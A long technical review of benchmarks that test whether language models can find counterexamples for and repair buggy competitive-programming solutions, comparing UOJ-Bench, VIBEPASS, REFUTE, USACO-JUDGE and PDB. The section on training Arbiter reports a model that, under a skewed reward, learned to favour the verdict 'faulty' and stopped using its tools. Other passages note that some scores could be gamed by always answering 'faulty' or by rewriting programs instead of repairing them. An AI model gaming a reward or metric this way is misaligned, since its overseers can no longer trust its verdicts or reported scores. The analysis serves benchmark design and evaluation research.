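Custom checkers keep a useful number of problems in the benchmark. Judging from Xu and colleagues' published success rates, about 125 of the 1,046 programs (12%) in the covert hacking set belong to problems that need one. USACO-JUDGE needs them for six of its 39 problems. One of these checkers replays the submitted keystrokes to see whether they produce the required text. Deng and colleagues also had experienced competitive programmers write a validator for every USACO-JUDGE problem, because the USA Computing Olympiad publishes its tests and solutions but no validators.

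A checker can contain bugs too. In a Codeforces problem from CodeContests+, the program has to split a phone number into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens. The checker deleted all spaces before it examined the groups, so it would accept "1 2-34" for the number 1234. *CodeHacker* applies the same two-sided attack to checkers by having a model write a wrong output that looks right and a right output that looks unusual. To reduce the risk that the "right" output is actually wrong, the model must use a small input and show its reasoning, and a second model reviews the result.

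The effect of each improvement on 1,000 problems with custom checkers was:

| Version of CodeContests+ | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| With revised validators | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| With revised checkers as well | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| With new tests as well | 96.05% | 96.38% |

Removing invalid tests slightly reduced the share of wrong programs that the dataset rejected, because some of them had failed only on invalid inputs. Those programs had been labelled correctly, but for a bad reason. The revised checkers improved both columns, which suggests that the old ones had accepted some wrong programs and rejected some correct ones.

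By far the largest gain came from new tests, which the system built to break particular wrong programs that the old tests had accepted. Part of the 12-point rise therefore probably comes from measuring the tests on the programs they were designed to break. The gain could be smaller on wrong programs the system has never seen.

### Programs that passed every official test

Even with a perfect validator and checker, a wrong program passes if no test triggers its bug. To measure how often this happens, Xu and colleagues used 5,060 UOJ submissions that had full scores and still passed every test, including those added after earlier hacks. They called the set Zero-Day-Hacking-5K, after the security term for an unreported flaw. They chose more submissions from problems with more past hacks, where hidden bugs were more likely.

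GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, broke over 10% of these programs, but only with many attempts. With ten attempts per program, it broke 269 (5.3%). It also broke 200 (4.1%) of a separate set of 4,854 accepted submissions drawn uniformly at random, again with ten attempts each. The 4.1% figure is the best guide to UOJ as a whole, but it is a minimum, because more attempts would probably expose more bugs.

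The bugs were spread unevenly across problems. For around 30 problems, the model broke more than 5% of the programs, and for about 20 of those it broke more than 10%. Weak tests for one problem can therefore let many wrong programs through.

Xu and colleagues confirmed the hacks using UOJ's usual rerun of accepted submissions. If only a few submissions fail and the official reference passes, the site treats the hack as real. If the reference fails, usually along with most of the accepted submissions, the administrators investigate. The researchers also released some of the hacks on the live site, and several users corrected their submissions after receiving the automatic notice.

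*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, from August 2026, examined 20,375 accepted C++ submissions to 106 AtCoder problems of medium difficulty. Each agent saw the problem statement and one accepted solution, but not the official tests or the programs under examination, and wrote up to 50 inputs per problem. For the expected output, the researchers used the answer on which eight accepted solutions agreed. They then checked the bugs that Codex's tests had exposed:

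| Step | Programs left |
|---|---|
| Codex's tests expose a bug, and the official tests show no wrong answer or crash | 746 |
| Remove programs that the official tests catch by running out of time | 736 |
| Remove failures that don't recur reliably | 729 |
| Remove cases where a larger group of accepted solutions agrees with the program | 604 |
| Remove harmless rounding differences | 589 |

The remaining 589 programs are 2.9% of the sample. They cover 74 of the 106 problems, so the errors aren't confined to a few badly tested problems. All five agents together found 906 wrong programs, or 4.4% of the sample. A human check of 203 of these overturned none.

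The UOJ and AtCoder rates are close, but the UOJ figure includes programs that are too slow on some inputs, while the AtCoder audit does not count timeouts.

Some of the missed bugs show up on tiny inputs. One AtCoder problem asks for the length of the longest substring that appears twice in a string without overlapping. An accepted program passes every official test but prints 0 for "aa", where the answer is 1 because "a" appears twice. The program handles the first row of its table separately and doesn't update the best length there.

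Deng and colleagues found similar bugs in programs with full official scores at the USA Computing Olympiad. They used Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model they had trained to judge programs and produce counterexamples. In one problem, the program must build a list that obeys given rules about the smallest or largest number in parts of the list, or print −1 if no such list exists. The accepted program initially sets the required minimum for every position to 0, but later treats a stored 0 as a sign that the position has no minimum rule.

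But 0 is also a legal minimum. Arbiter proposed a one-number list whose minimum must be 0. The list [0] satisfies this rule, but the program discards the rule and prints −1. Programmers call a value with a special meaning like this a sentinel, and it causes errors when the same value can occur as ordinary data. Similarly, the largest-sum program's starting value of 0 can be mistaken for a real sum.

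Arbiter found the bug by reading the code and demonstrated it with a 14-byte input. Deng and colleagues' judge then confirmed that the input was valid and that the code failed on it. In their evaluation, a confirmed counterexample overrides the official verdict, so a model doesn't lose credit for rejecting a program that the official tests wrongly accepted. They also gave Arbiter a small extra reward during training for overturning a verdict this way.

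### When the reference is wrong

The reference solutions in VIBEPASS are also accepted submissions, so they can contain the same kinds of hidden bug. Bansal and colleagues kept the fastest one for each problem, which does not favour correctness. At the error rates found in the AtCoder audit, 2.9% to 4.4%, two or three of the 76 references would be wrong. This estimate is rough because the audit covered C++ programs for other problems, while the VIBEPASS references are in Python.

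Even two or three wrong references can do harm, although each passes every official test. A model looking for bugs deliberately tries unusual inputs, and an accepted program is most likely to fail on those.

Suppose the reference for the largest-sum problem starts `best` at 0, and no official test contains an all-negative list. The buggy program in the task instead ignores the last number. A model proposes the input [−3, −2, −1] and correctly predicts −1. The buggy program prints −2, so the input exposes the bug. But the reference prints 0, and VIBEPASS requires the predicted output to match the reference, so the model gets no credit for a complete test, while a model that wrongly predicted 0 would get full credit.

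More references reduce this risk. In the AtCoder study, comparing against a single accepted solution exposed only 92.5% of the 589 wrong programs on the same inputs. In most of the other cases, that solution had presumably given the same wrong answer as the program. Comparing against three accepted solutions exposed all 589.

Agreement between several references does not prove that their answer is right. On one AtCoder problem, the answer from the eight references made 123 accepted programs look wrong. When the researchers compared that answer with the outputs of 200 accepted submissions, most of the outputs matched those of the 123 programs, so the researchers withdrew all 123 failures. Two similar corrections elsewhere brought the number withdrawn to 125, or 17% of the 729 failures that Codex's tests had reliably produced.

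Using models as extra voters is also risky because they often make the same mistake. On newer Codeforces problems, the researchers compared the answers of three accepted human solutions with those of a group of model-written programs that had passed the sample tests. For 15 of 1,795 inputs, the model programs gave another answer more often than the human one. The researchers concluded that the human answer was right in all 15 cases, and they confirmed 13 of them by brute force, using a simple, slow program that tries every possibility.

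Brute force is useful because it doesn't depend on the clever step that the other programs may have got wrong. For the largest-sum problem, a brute-force program would add up every non-empty run and keep the largest total. It would be far too slow for 100,000 numbers, but it could check the reference on thousands of short lists, including all-negative ones. A brute-force program can still be wrong if its author misreads the problem statement. In the AtCoder audit, one independently written solver was based on the same misreading as the buggy submissions, and the researchers needed two separate brute-force methods to determine which answers were correct.

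### Repairs that pass and are still wrong

Incomplete tests affect repair scores more directly, because a repair in VIBEPASS only has to pass the official tests. Suppose a model replaces `best = 0` in the largest-sum program with `best = -1000`. The new program correctly returns −1 for [−3, −1, −2], so the repair passes if that is the only all-negative list in the official tests. But the program returns −1000 for [−5000], and it still fails on any list whose numbers are all below −1000.

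People also make shallow repairs. When Xu and colleagues collected pairs of faulty and corrected programs from UOJ, they had to filter out "corrections" that just printed the right answer for the input used in the hack. UOJ-Bench makes such repairs less likely to pass by testing them on the inputs added by earlier hacks as well as the standard tests.

Bansal and colleagues don't report rechecking the repairs with stronger tests, so it is unclear how many incorrect repairs pass. *CodeHacker* found that when programs that models wrote from scratch were run on stricter tests, the success rates of five model configurations fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5 Mini moved from 0.2 points behind Gemini 3 Flash to 0.2 points ahead. Those differences are too small to rank the two models meaningfully, but the change shows that weak tests can affect the order of models with close scores. The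 error could be larger for repairs, because a faulty program that already passes most tests may need only a superficial change to pass the rest.

Better tests are fairly easy to produce. The AtCoder researchers also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write tests for 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026 whose only public tests were the samples. They ran the new tests on 63 incorrect model-written programs that had passed the samples. With up to 50 inputs per problem, Claude Code's tests exposed 95.2% of these programs, compared with 80.9% for the same number of inputs from the CodeContests+ method and 45.3% for random ones. The 63 programs include only those that at least one of the compared methods exposed, so the percentages rank the methods but don't measure how many bugs all of them missed.

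On the AtCoder problems, Claude Code took a median of 5.8 minutes per problem and Codex took 12.9. At those rates, an agent working on one problem at a time could write extra tests for all 76 VIBEPASS problems in about 7 to 16 hours. Those tests could then be used to check every reference and every repair. Attacking each program separately is much more expensive. Xu and colleagues estimate that doing so for UOJ's roughly 100,000 annual submissions would cost about $100,000 a year, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging.

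## Testing whether models can find the bug

A model can prove that it has found a bug by writing a test that exposes it. Bansal and colleagues score each test that a model proposes for VIBEPASS on four measures:

- **Valid input** ($V_I$): the validator accepts the input.
- **Right output** ($V_{IO}$): the input is valid and the model predicts the correct output for it.
- **Separating input** ($D_I$): the input is valid, and the buggy program and the reference solution give different outputs on it.
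- **Full test** ($D_{IO}$): the input is valid and separates the programs, and the predicted output is correct.

The table below shows how five tests of the largest-sum program would score. The last row gives the average scores of the study's 12 models when the prompt stated that the program was wrong.

| Proposed test | Valid input | Right output | Separating input | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
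| [ ], expecting 0 | No | No | No | No |
| [3, −4, 2], expecting 5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| [3, −4, 2], expecting 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| [−5, −2], expecting −7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| [−5, −2], expecting −2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average of 12 models | 86.4% | 78.1% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Models fail most often at choosing the input. On average, 22.6% of the tests had a valid input that didn't separate the two programs, and another 2.5% had a separating input but the wrong output. This fits the largest-sum example, where the hard part is thinking of an all-negative list. The correct output is then just the largest number in the list.

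Scores for full tests ranged from 79.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 26.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model. Flash-Lite wrote valid inputs more often than Opus (89.6% against 84.4%), but only about a third of its valid inputs separated the programs, while nearly all of Opus's did. Most of Opus's failures were therefore invalid inputs. Seven of the other ten models scored between 63% and 73%. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment once, on 173 programs, so chance could easily change the order of these seven.

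### When the model isn't told about the bug

The average score for full tests fell from 61.3% to 49.9% in the bug-discovery setting, where a model writes a test only if it classifies the program as faulty.

Most of this loss came from faulty programs that the models accepted as correct, which were 28.6% of the total on average. In the separate bug-aware run, the models produced full tests for about a third of these programs, which accounts for roughly 9 of the 11 points between the two settings.

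GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, had the largest drop, from 52.0% to 17.9%. More than half of the drop came from programs that the model had correctly called faulty. It found separating inputs for 35.3% of all the programs but predicted the right output for only about half of those, compared with 90% of its separating inputs when it was told about the bug. Having to judge the program first seems to have made the model worse at the rest of the task, though a single run isn't enough to show why.

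Stronger models lost less. Opus 4.6 lost 4.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.6. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points. That is a difference of only one program out of 173, but in their online summary Bansal and colleagues use it as an example of a model that does worse when it knows about the bug.

Their other evidence comes only from programs that a model had recognised as faulty in the bug-discovery run. On these, six of the 12 models produced more full tests in that run than in the bug-aware run. This comparison favours the bug-discovery run, because a model often recognises a fault by finding an input that triggers it, whereas the bug-aware run was a fresh attempt in which the model could miss the same bug by chance.

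### Coding ability and bug finding

Bansal and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning "does not scale with general coding ability", but across the 12 models they tested, better problem solvers were clearly better at finding bugs. They measured how many of the 76 problems each model could solve from scratch. The correlation between solving problems and writing full tests, calculated from their table, is about 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none.

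Much of that correlation comes from the two models with the lowest test scores, Flash-Lite and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. Without them it falls to about 0.54, and ten unrelated pairs of scores would show a correlation at least that high about one time in nine. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.1% of the problems and Sonnet 4.6 solved 57.9%, yet Sonnet wrote full tests slightly more often (70.5% against 68.8%). The claim is therefore reasonable for the stronger models in VIBEPASS but not for the whole group.

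UOJ-Bench gives less support to the claim. The same calculation for the eight models in Xu and colleagues' main comparison gives a correlation of about 0.97 between solving problems and breaking programs with covert errors. Without the two weakest models, the correlation is still about 0.93. Xu and colleagues conclude that models better at coding are also better at debugging.

They also compared programs for problems that a model had solved with programs for problems it had failed. Gemini 3 Pro broke 59.7% of the programs for problems it had solved and 29.7% of the rest. Solving a problem is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for breaking a wrong solution to it. Some of the difference is probably due to difficulty rather than to knowing the solution, because the problems that Gemini solved were also easier, and programs for easy problems are easier to break.

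### The low scores in REFUTE

In February 2025, Sinha and colleagues reported a much larger gap between solving problems and finding bugs. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model they tested, found a failing input for fewer than 10% of the programs in REFUTE, although they estimated that it could solve 48.7% of the problems.

They didn't measure that 48.7% directly. They took o3-mini's reported Codeforces rating of 2130 and used the standard rating formula to estimate its chance of solving a problem rated $p$:

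$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(p-2130)/400}}$$

The formula gives a 50% chance for a problem rated 2130 and about a 9% chance for one rated 2530. Sinha and colleagues averaged these chances over all the problems in the set.

They then gave the models several kinds of help:

| Help given | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Three worked examples | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| The correct solution | 4.6% | 9.3% |
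| Running code | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Running code, with a worked demonstration | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Instructions to use random search | 4.0% | 8.3% |

None of it made much difference. When given the correct solution, o3-mini found a failing input for 30 of the 324 programs instead of 28. A model that can see both programs can look for the line where they differ, but it still has to construct an input that makes the incorrect one fail.

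In the experiments with code execution, the model could run programs up to ten times before submitting an input. DeepSeek R1 had submitted 45 invalid inputs without tools. Running code stopped these invalid submissions, but the model broke only about nine more programs.

In the random search, the model wrote an input generator and a simple, slow solution to compare with the faulty program. On average, 35% of the runs ended with an incorrect counterexample, usually because the model's simple solution was wrong. However, random search let o3-mini break 6% of the programs that its earlier attempts had all missed.

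Sinha and colleagues infer that refuting a wrong solution can be harder for a model than solving the problem. But the way they selected examples made only refuting harder, because it favoured wrong programs that were hard to break and removed only the easiest problems.

The gap is much smaller in UOJ-Bench. Xu and colleagues' figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro had solved the problems behind about 48% of the programs with covert errors, and it broke 44% of those programs. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two figures are about 19% and 20%. The average scores in VIBEPASS were also close, at 63.1% for solving problems and 61.3% for writing full tests.

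### Newer models on the same programs

The scores in REFUTE are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model in UOJ-Bench's main comparison, but Xu and colleagues also report results for GPT-5.2 by type of failure. These imply that GPT-5.2 broke 613 of the 1,046 programs with covert errors, or 58.6%, in one attempt each. The abstract says that even the strongest models miss more than half of these errors, but by this count GPT-5.2 missed fewer than half.

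In their October 2026 study, Deng and colleagues ran newer models on the same programs, again with one attempt and no tools. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1% of the programs and GPT-5.5 broke 77.0%. These seem to be the newest models with published results on any of these benchmarks.

The newer models also had a harder task. Xu and colleagues' prompt said that the code was buggy, while Deng and colleagues asked the model to decide whether to accept it. The difference may not matter much for some models. GPT-OSS-120B, which was tested in both studies, broke 20.2% of the programs when told the code was buggy and 20.1% when not told. Its scores in VIBEPASS's two settings were also almost the same.

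### Repeated attempts

A contest judge can check a proposed input automatically, so a model can keep trying until one works. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt on a program has an independent chance $p$ of success, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with only a 3% chance per attempt would break the program within 100 attempts about 95% of the time.

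Xu and colleagues let Gemini 3 Pro make up to 100 attempts on each of 100 randomly chosen programs with covert errors, and it broke 93 of them. Its success rate averaged 44% but varied widely between programs. If every program had a 44% chance of breaking on each attempt, five attempts would break about 94% of them, and practically none would survive 100.

At the token counts and prices that Xu and colleagues list, one attempt costs about 26 cents with Gemini 3 Pro and about 0.06 cents with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B, the weaker model, can therefore make roughly 400 attempts for the price of one by Gemini 3 Pro, and it was more successful for the same money.

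GPT-OSS-120B made up to 20,000 attempts per program, at a reported cost of about $1 per problem. At the listed prices, 20,000 full attempts would cost about $12.50, so the $1 figure presumably assumes that the model stops once it succeeds.

### Why feedback helped in one study and not another

Xu and colleagues also tried giving GPT-OSS-120B feedback after each failed attempt. The model received the error if its input was invalid, or the program's output if the input was valid but didn't break the program. Over ten turns, it did about as well as with ten independent attempts.

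This is probably because a failed attack gives the model little information. Suppose a model tries [4, −1, 2] on the largest-sum program and the program prints 5, which is correct. The model can rule out that input, but the result doesn't suggest trying an all-negative list. The model may also keep pursuing the same wrong idea, while a fresh attempt might start with a better one.

Tools helped much more in Deng and colleagues' study. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke 16.1% of the faulty programs in UOJ-Bench and USACO-JUDGE without tools, and 40.6% when it could write and run its own code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another open model, improved from 31.3% to 57.8%.

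The difference probably comes from how much a model can learn before it answers. Deng and colleagues allowed up to 30 tool calls, and a single call can test thousands of inputs. In one example, their own model, Arbiter, compared a program with a simple, slow solution on 100,000 random inputs. Xu and colleagues gave feedback on one input per turn. The models in REFUTE could also run code, but only ten times. They were also older, and random inputs rarely break the programs they were given.

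### Why judging needs correct programs

Bansal and colleagues report an average "judgment accuracy" of 71.4% for VIBEPASS, but the score covers only faulty programs. The benchmark has 173 of these, and all 12 scores correspond to a whole number of programs out of 173. Flash-Lite's 39.9%, for example, is 69 out of 173. If the scores also covered an equal number of correct programs, they would be out of 346, and about half of them should not match a whole number out of 173.

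The score is therefore a detection rate, the share of faulty programs that a model calls faulty, so a model that always answered "faulty" would score 100%. The same strategy would help in the full bug-discovery task, because false alarms aren't penalized and the model would never miss a chance to write a test. Flash-Lite's low score may mean that it can't tell good code from bad, or only that it is reluctant to call code faulty.

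Correct programs are controls that separate these explanations. VIBEPASS has an accepted solution for each problem, but people wrote the accepted solutions and models wrote all the faulty programs, so a model might tell the two groups apart by style. Accepted programs written by models would be better controls.

Gu and colleagues included such controls in 2024. For each problem, they gave the models five correct programs and five plausible but wrong ones ("counterfeits"), so guessing would be right 50% of the time. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, and GPT-4 about 80%. All except GPT-4 did much better on the correct programs than on the counterfeits, which shows that they were biased towards accepting code.

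Another experiment suggests where the bias comes from. Models were given a program without the problem statement and asked what it would print for a given input. When a counterfeit would print a wrong answer, the models often predicted what a correct program would print. For example, the largest-sum program prints 0 for [−3, −1, −2], but a model that made this mistake would predict the correct answer, −1, and miss the bug.

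USACO-JUDGE has two faulty programs for every correct one. The next table shows why including correct programs matters. The first column of results comes from UOJ-Bench's covert errors, where every program is faulty, and the other columns come from the hard half of USACO-JUDGE.

| Model | Faulty UOJ programs called faulty | Correct programs accepted | All verdicts correct | Faulty programs broken |
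|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "faulty" | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | – |
| Qwen3.6, no tools | 87.6% | 24.6% | 64.6% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.6, with tools | 67.4% | 61.4% | 65.3% | 45.9% |
| Arbiter, with tools | 83.4% | 67.3% | 84.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 75.7% | 67.6% | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 89.9% | 80.5% | 90.8% | 92.0% |

Qwen3.6 without tools did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on the UOJ programs, but it accepted only a quarter of the correct programs in USACO-JUDGE, and its verdicts there were slightly worse than always answering "faulty". With tools, Qwen3.6 called fewer faulty programs faulty but broke twice as many, so it improved despite its lower detection rate on UOJ.

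### Training a model to judge

Arbiter is a version of Qwen3.6 that Deng and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. They first rewarded the model only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could earn a high reward by favouring the verdict "faulty". Its reward rose, but its accuracy on separate test programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it almost stopped using its tools.

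They then changed the reward for faulty programs. A correct verdict earned only 0.05 points out of 1, while an input that broke the program earned 0.75. Most of the rest was for steps towards finding that input, such as writing a valid one. Accepting a correct program still earned the full point, because no single input can prove a program correct.

Training raised the share of correct verdicts on the full USACO-JUDGE benchmark from 71.4% to 87.4%. Across both benchmarks, the share of faulty programs that the model broke rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. Arbiter broke more programs in one attempt than Qwen3.6 without tools did in eight.

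Finding an input that breaks a program is fairly good evidence that a model has understood the bug, though it could have found the input by luck. To check this, Deng and colleagues had three competitive programmers review 400 of Arbiter's explanations. When the program compiled and Arbiter reported a counterexample, the counterexample worked in 71.6% of cases where the explanation was correct and in 10.3% of cases where it was wrong or empty.

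In another experiment, they added a penalty for accepting faulty programs. On the hard half of USACO-JUDGE, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version because a model that rejects too many programs can discard a good solution.

### What an alarm is worth

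Faulty programs are usually rarer in practice than in a benchmark, which makes false alarms more important. Suppose a model checks 1,000 programs, of which 5% are faulty. It detects 80% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejects 20% of the correct ones:

| | Programs | Called faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 50 | 40 |
| Correct | 950 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms, about 17%, are right. If the model caught every faulty program, that share would rise only to 21%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% instead would raise it to 46%.

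These rates are realistic for difficult programs. On the hard half of USACO-JUDGE, GPT-5.5 detected about 96% of the faulty programs but also rejected about 20% of the correct ones. If 5% of the code were faulty, only about one in five of the programs it rejected would have a bug. On the easy half, where it rejected only about 3% of the correct programs, about three in five would. In the studies of UOJ and AtCoder, about 4% of accepted contest submissions turned out to be wrong, which is close to the assumed 5%.

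Requiring a confirmed counterexample would remove nearly all the false alarms but would miss some bugs. On the hard half of USACO-JUDGE, Arbiter identified about 93% of the faulty programs as faulty but found counterexamples for only 79% of them. Confirming a counterexample also requires a validator and a reference solution, which are available on contest sites but not in most software projects. Without them, a person has to work out whether the input is allowed and what the program should have printed.

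## Testing whether models can fix the bug

Bansal and colleagues ran VIBEPASS's repair task in three settings, and in all of them the model was told that the program was wrong. In the first, the model had no test. In the second, the prompt included a test that the same model had written in a separate run. In the third, the model wrote a test and then repaired the program in the same response.

The supplied "external" test is no more reliable than the model that wrote it. Only 56.3% of the supplied tests exposed the bug and had the right expected output, compared with 54.7% of the tests that models wrote during the repair.

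| Model | No test | Supplied test | Own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.5% | 67.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 58.5% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 35.0% | 39.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.0% | 29.5% | 15.5% |
| Average of 11 models | 47.6% | 45.9% | 41.6% |

On average, models were slightly less successful at repairing bugs when they had a test. Supplied tests raised the scores of five models, lowered those of five others and left one unchanged, which could easily be chance in a single run. Models' own tests lowered scores more, but unevenly. Google's three models lost between 13.5 and 15 points each, while the other eight lost about 3 on average.

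These percentages almost certainly don't come from the 173 programs in the finished benchmark. All 33 success rates behind the averages are multiples of 0.5, as they would be with 200 programs. With 173, each program would account for about 0.58 percentage points. The paper's text also lists a test score of 74.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while its table lists 71.5%, so some of the results may come from an earlier version of the benchmark.

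### When both tests work

Bansal and colleagues then compared the three settings using only programs for which both tests correctly exposed the bug. This left 32 to 115 programs per model, with a median of 89.

| Setting | All programs | Both tests worked |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 47.6% | 63.9% |
| Supplied test | 45.9% | 57.8% |
| Own test | 41.6% | 64.2% |

The second column is higher mainly because the programs are easier. Even without a test, the score rises by 16 points, so a model can often fix a bug unaided if it can expose that bug twice.

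The effect of the tests changes too. Writing a test lowers a model's score by 6 points over all programs but not at all when both tests work, so the whole loss comes from programs where at least one test didn't work. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to bad tests misleading the model into patching the wrong thing. Their explanation fits the models' own tests but not the supplied ones, which lowered scores by only 1.7 points overall but by 6.1 points when both tests worked. On the remaining programs, where more of them were bad, the supplied tests must have helped slightly more than they hurt.

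The restricted comparison also favours a model's own tests. A model that writes a working test has usually understood the bug, and it repairs the program in the same response. A supplied test comes from another run, so its success is a weaker predictor of how well the repair run will go. Given this advantage, the 0.3-point gain over no test is little evidence that writing a test helps. The 6.4-point lead over supplied tests is statistically significant (p < 0.05) but may partly reflect the choice of programs.

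Individual models varied widely. The coding version of GPT-5.2 did 16.9 points better with its own tests than with supplied ones, while Flash-Lite did 28.1 points worse. Flash-Lite wrote so few working tests that its comparison covers only 32 programs, and the drop amounts to nine of them.

### Repairing or starting again

The main objection to these scores is that a model can pass without finding the bug if it ignores the faulty program and writes a new one. VIBEPASS would count the new program as a successful repair.

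The scores are consistent with models often rewriting programs from scratch instead of repairing them. Across the 11 models in Bansal and colleagues' table, the correlation between solving problems from scratch and repairing programs without a test is about 0.87, although they call the ability to write code a poor guide to repair. In UOJ-Bench, Xu and colleagues found that the eight models in their main comparison ranked in the same order for writing solutions and for repairing programs. A general ability that helps with both tasks would also produce this pattern.

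One check is to compare repair with a fresh attempt, since only a higher score for repair shows that the faulty code was useful. Gu and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with open models, telling them only that the program was wrong. With DeepSeek-Coder 33B, repair beat a fresh attempt on 35 of 81 HumanEval problems. In every other combination of model and dataset, repair did worse on a large majority of problems.

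VIBEPASS allows a rougher version of the same check with newer models. Besides the success rates above, Bansal and colleagues report a second set of repair scores, labelled pass@1. These average 58.6% without a test, 55.9% with a supplied test and 51.8% with a test the model wrote itself. The same models solved 60.4% of the problems from scratch. They conclude that even strong models find it harder to repair partly correct code than to write new code.

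However, five of the 11 models scored higher on repair without a test than on writing from scratch. Most of the others scored either slightly lower or about ten points lower, but NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano fell from 46.0% to 19.9%. Without Nemotron, the average is slightly higher for repair (62.5%) than for writing from scratch (61.8%). For most of these models, having the faulty program seems to have made little difference.

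### Limits on how much may change

UOJ-Bench makes rewriting harder by requiring a patch that changes no more than 10% of the program. Xu and colleagues calculated the similarity between an author's faulty and corrected versions, which had to be at least 0.95, as

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{L}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, and $L$ is the length of the longer version. In the largest-sum program, changing `0` to `numbers[0]` adds nine characters to a program of about 165. The similarity is 0.948, so the repair is well within the 10% limit, but the pair would just miss the threshold for selection. Most contest programs are longer, so a fix can change more characters and stay within the same limits.

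Gemini 3 Pro exceeded the 10% limit on only 13 of the 216 programs with covert errors. If all 13 repairs had been correct, its score would have risen from 48.2% to 54.2%.

Xu and colleagues also had the model return the whole program instead of a patch, and its score fell to 7.9%. The score was probably this low because they applied the 10% limit here too and most of the rewritten programs broke it. Free rewriting should have scored much higher, since Gemini 3 Pro could solve the problems behind about 43% of these programs from scratch. Xu and colleagues see the result as support for patches, which don't require the model to reproduce a long program.

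The best evidence of real repair comes from problems that a model couldn't solve. Gemini 3 Pro failed to write a correct solution for the problems behind 123 of the programs, yet it repaired 41 of those programs. It had only one attempt at each problem, so it might have solved some on another try. Even so, it would probably have repaired fewer than a third of the programs if it had merely been replacing them with solutions it already knew.

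A small patch does not show how the model arrived at it. The model could solve the problem from scratch, compare its solution with the faulty program and change only the lines that matter. It would still have to identify the faulty lines, unlike a model that submits a new program.

### Counting the necessary edits

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (PDB) measures unnecessary changes directly. The researchers, from the University of Southern California and elsewhere, planted up to four one-line bugs in each correct program, so they know which lines need changing. They score repairs on edit-level precision and bug-level recall:

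$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\hat{E}|}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F(\hat{C}_i)\,|E_i|, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F(\hat{C}_i).$$

The program has $k$ bugs, bug $i$ needs $|E_i|$ edited lines, and the model edited $|\hat{E}|$ lines in total. To check each bug separately, the researchers build a test program, $\hat{C}_i$, with the model's edit for bug $i$ and the known fix for every other bug. $F(\hat{C}_i)$ is 1 if this program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of the model's edits that were needed, and recall is the share of bugs that it fixed.

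Suppose the largest-sum program has two bugs, the starting value `best = 0` and a final line that reads `return -best`. Three possible repairs would score as follows:

| Repair | Precision | Recall | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the two faulty lines | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | Yes |
| Fixes both bugs and edits four other lines | 2/6 = 33% | 2/2 = 100% | Yes |
| Removes only the minus sign | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% | No |

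The strict formula would penalise a correct fix that takes more lines than the known one. In the main results, the researchers therefore allow up to two extra lines per bug if the fix stops working without them. The four other edits in the second repair above would still count against the model.

The benchmark has 5,751 programs with one-line bugs. The researchers removed another 1,840 that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly, which lowers all the scores. They asked every model to change as little as possible. The results for five of the nine were:

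| Model | Precision | Recall | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

DeepSeek ranks first by tests passed, although more than half of its edits were unnecessary. On a smaller set of 256 programs with bugs of two to four lines, GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest pass rate of three models (77.0%), but its precision was only 27.9%.

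Precision depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers let models debug freely, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's was below 20%. Models can evidently make smaller edits when told to, but they don't by default. Letting models revise their repairs up to three times raised the pass rate but not the precision, even when they could see the tests and error messages.

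Low precision usually means that the model found the bug and then kept editing, rather than that it wrote a new program. The researchers inspected a sample of repairs by hand. Among those that passed the tests with unnecessary edits, only 7.8% had regenerated the whole solution, while 66.8% had changed blocks of code that were already correct and another 9.8% had added redundant checks.

### Comparison with the programmer's own fix

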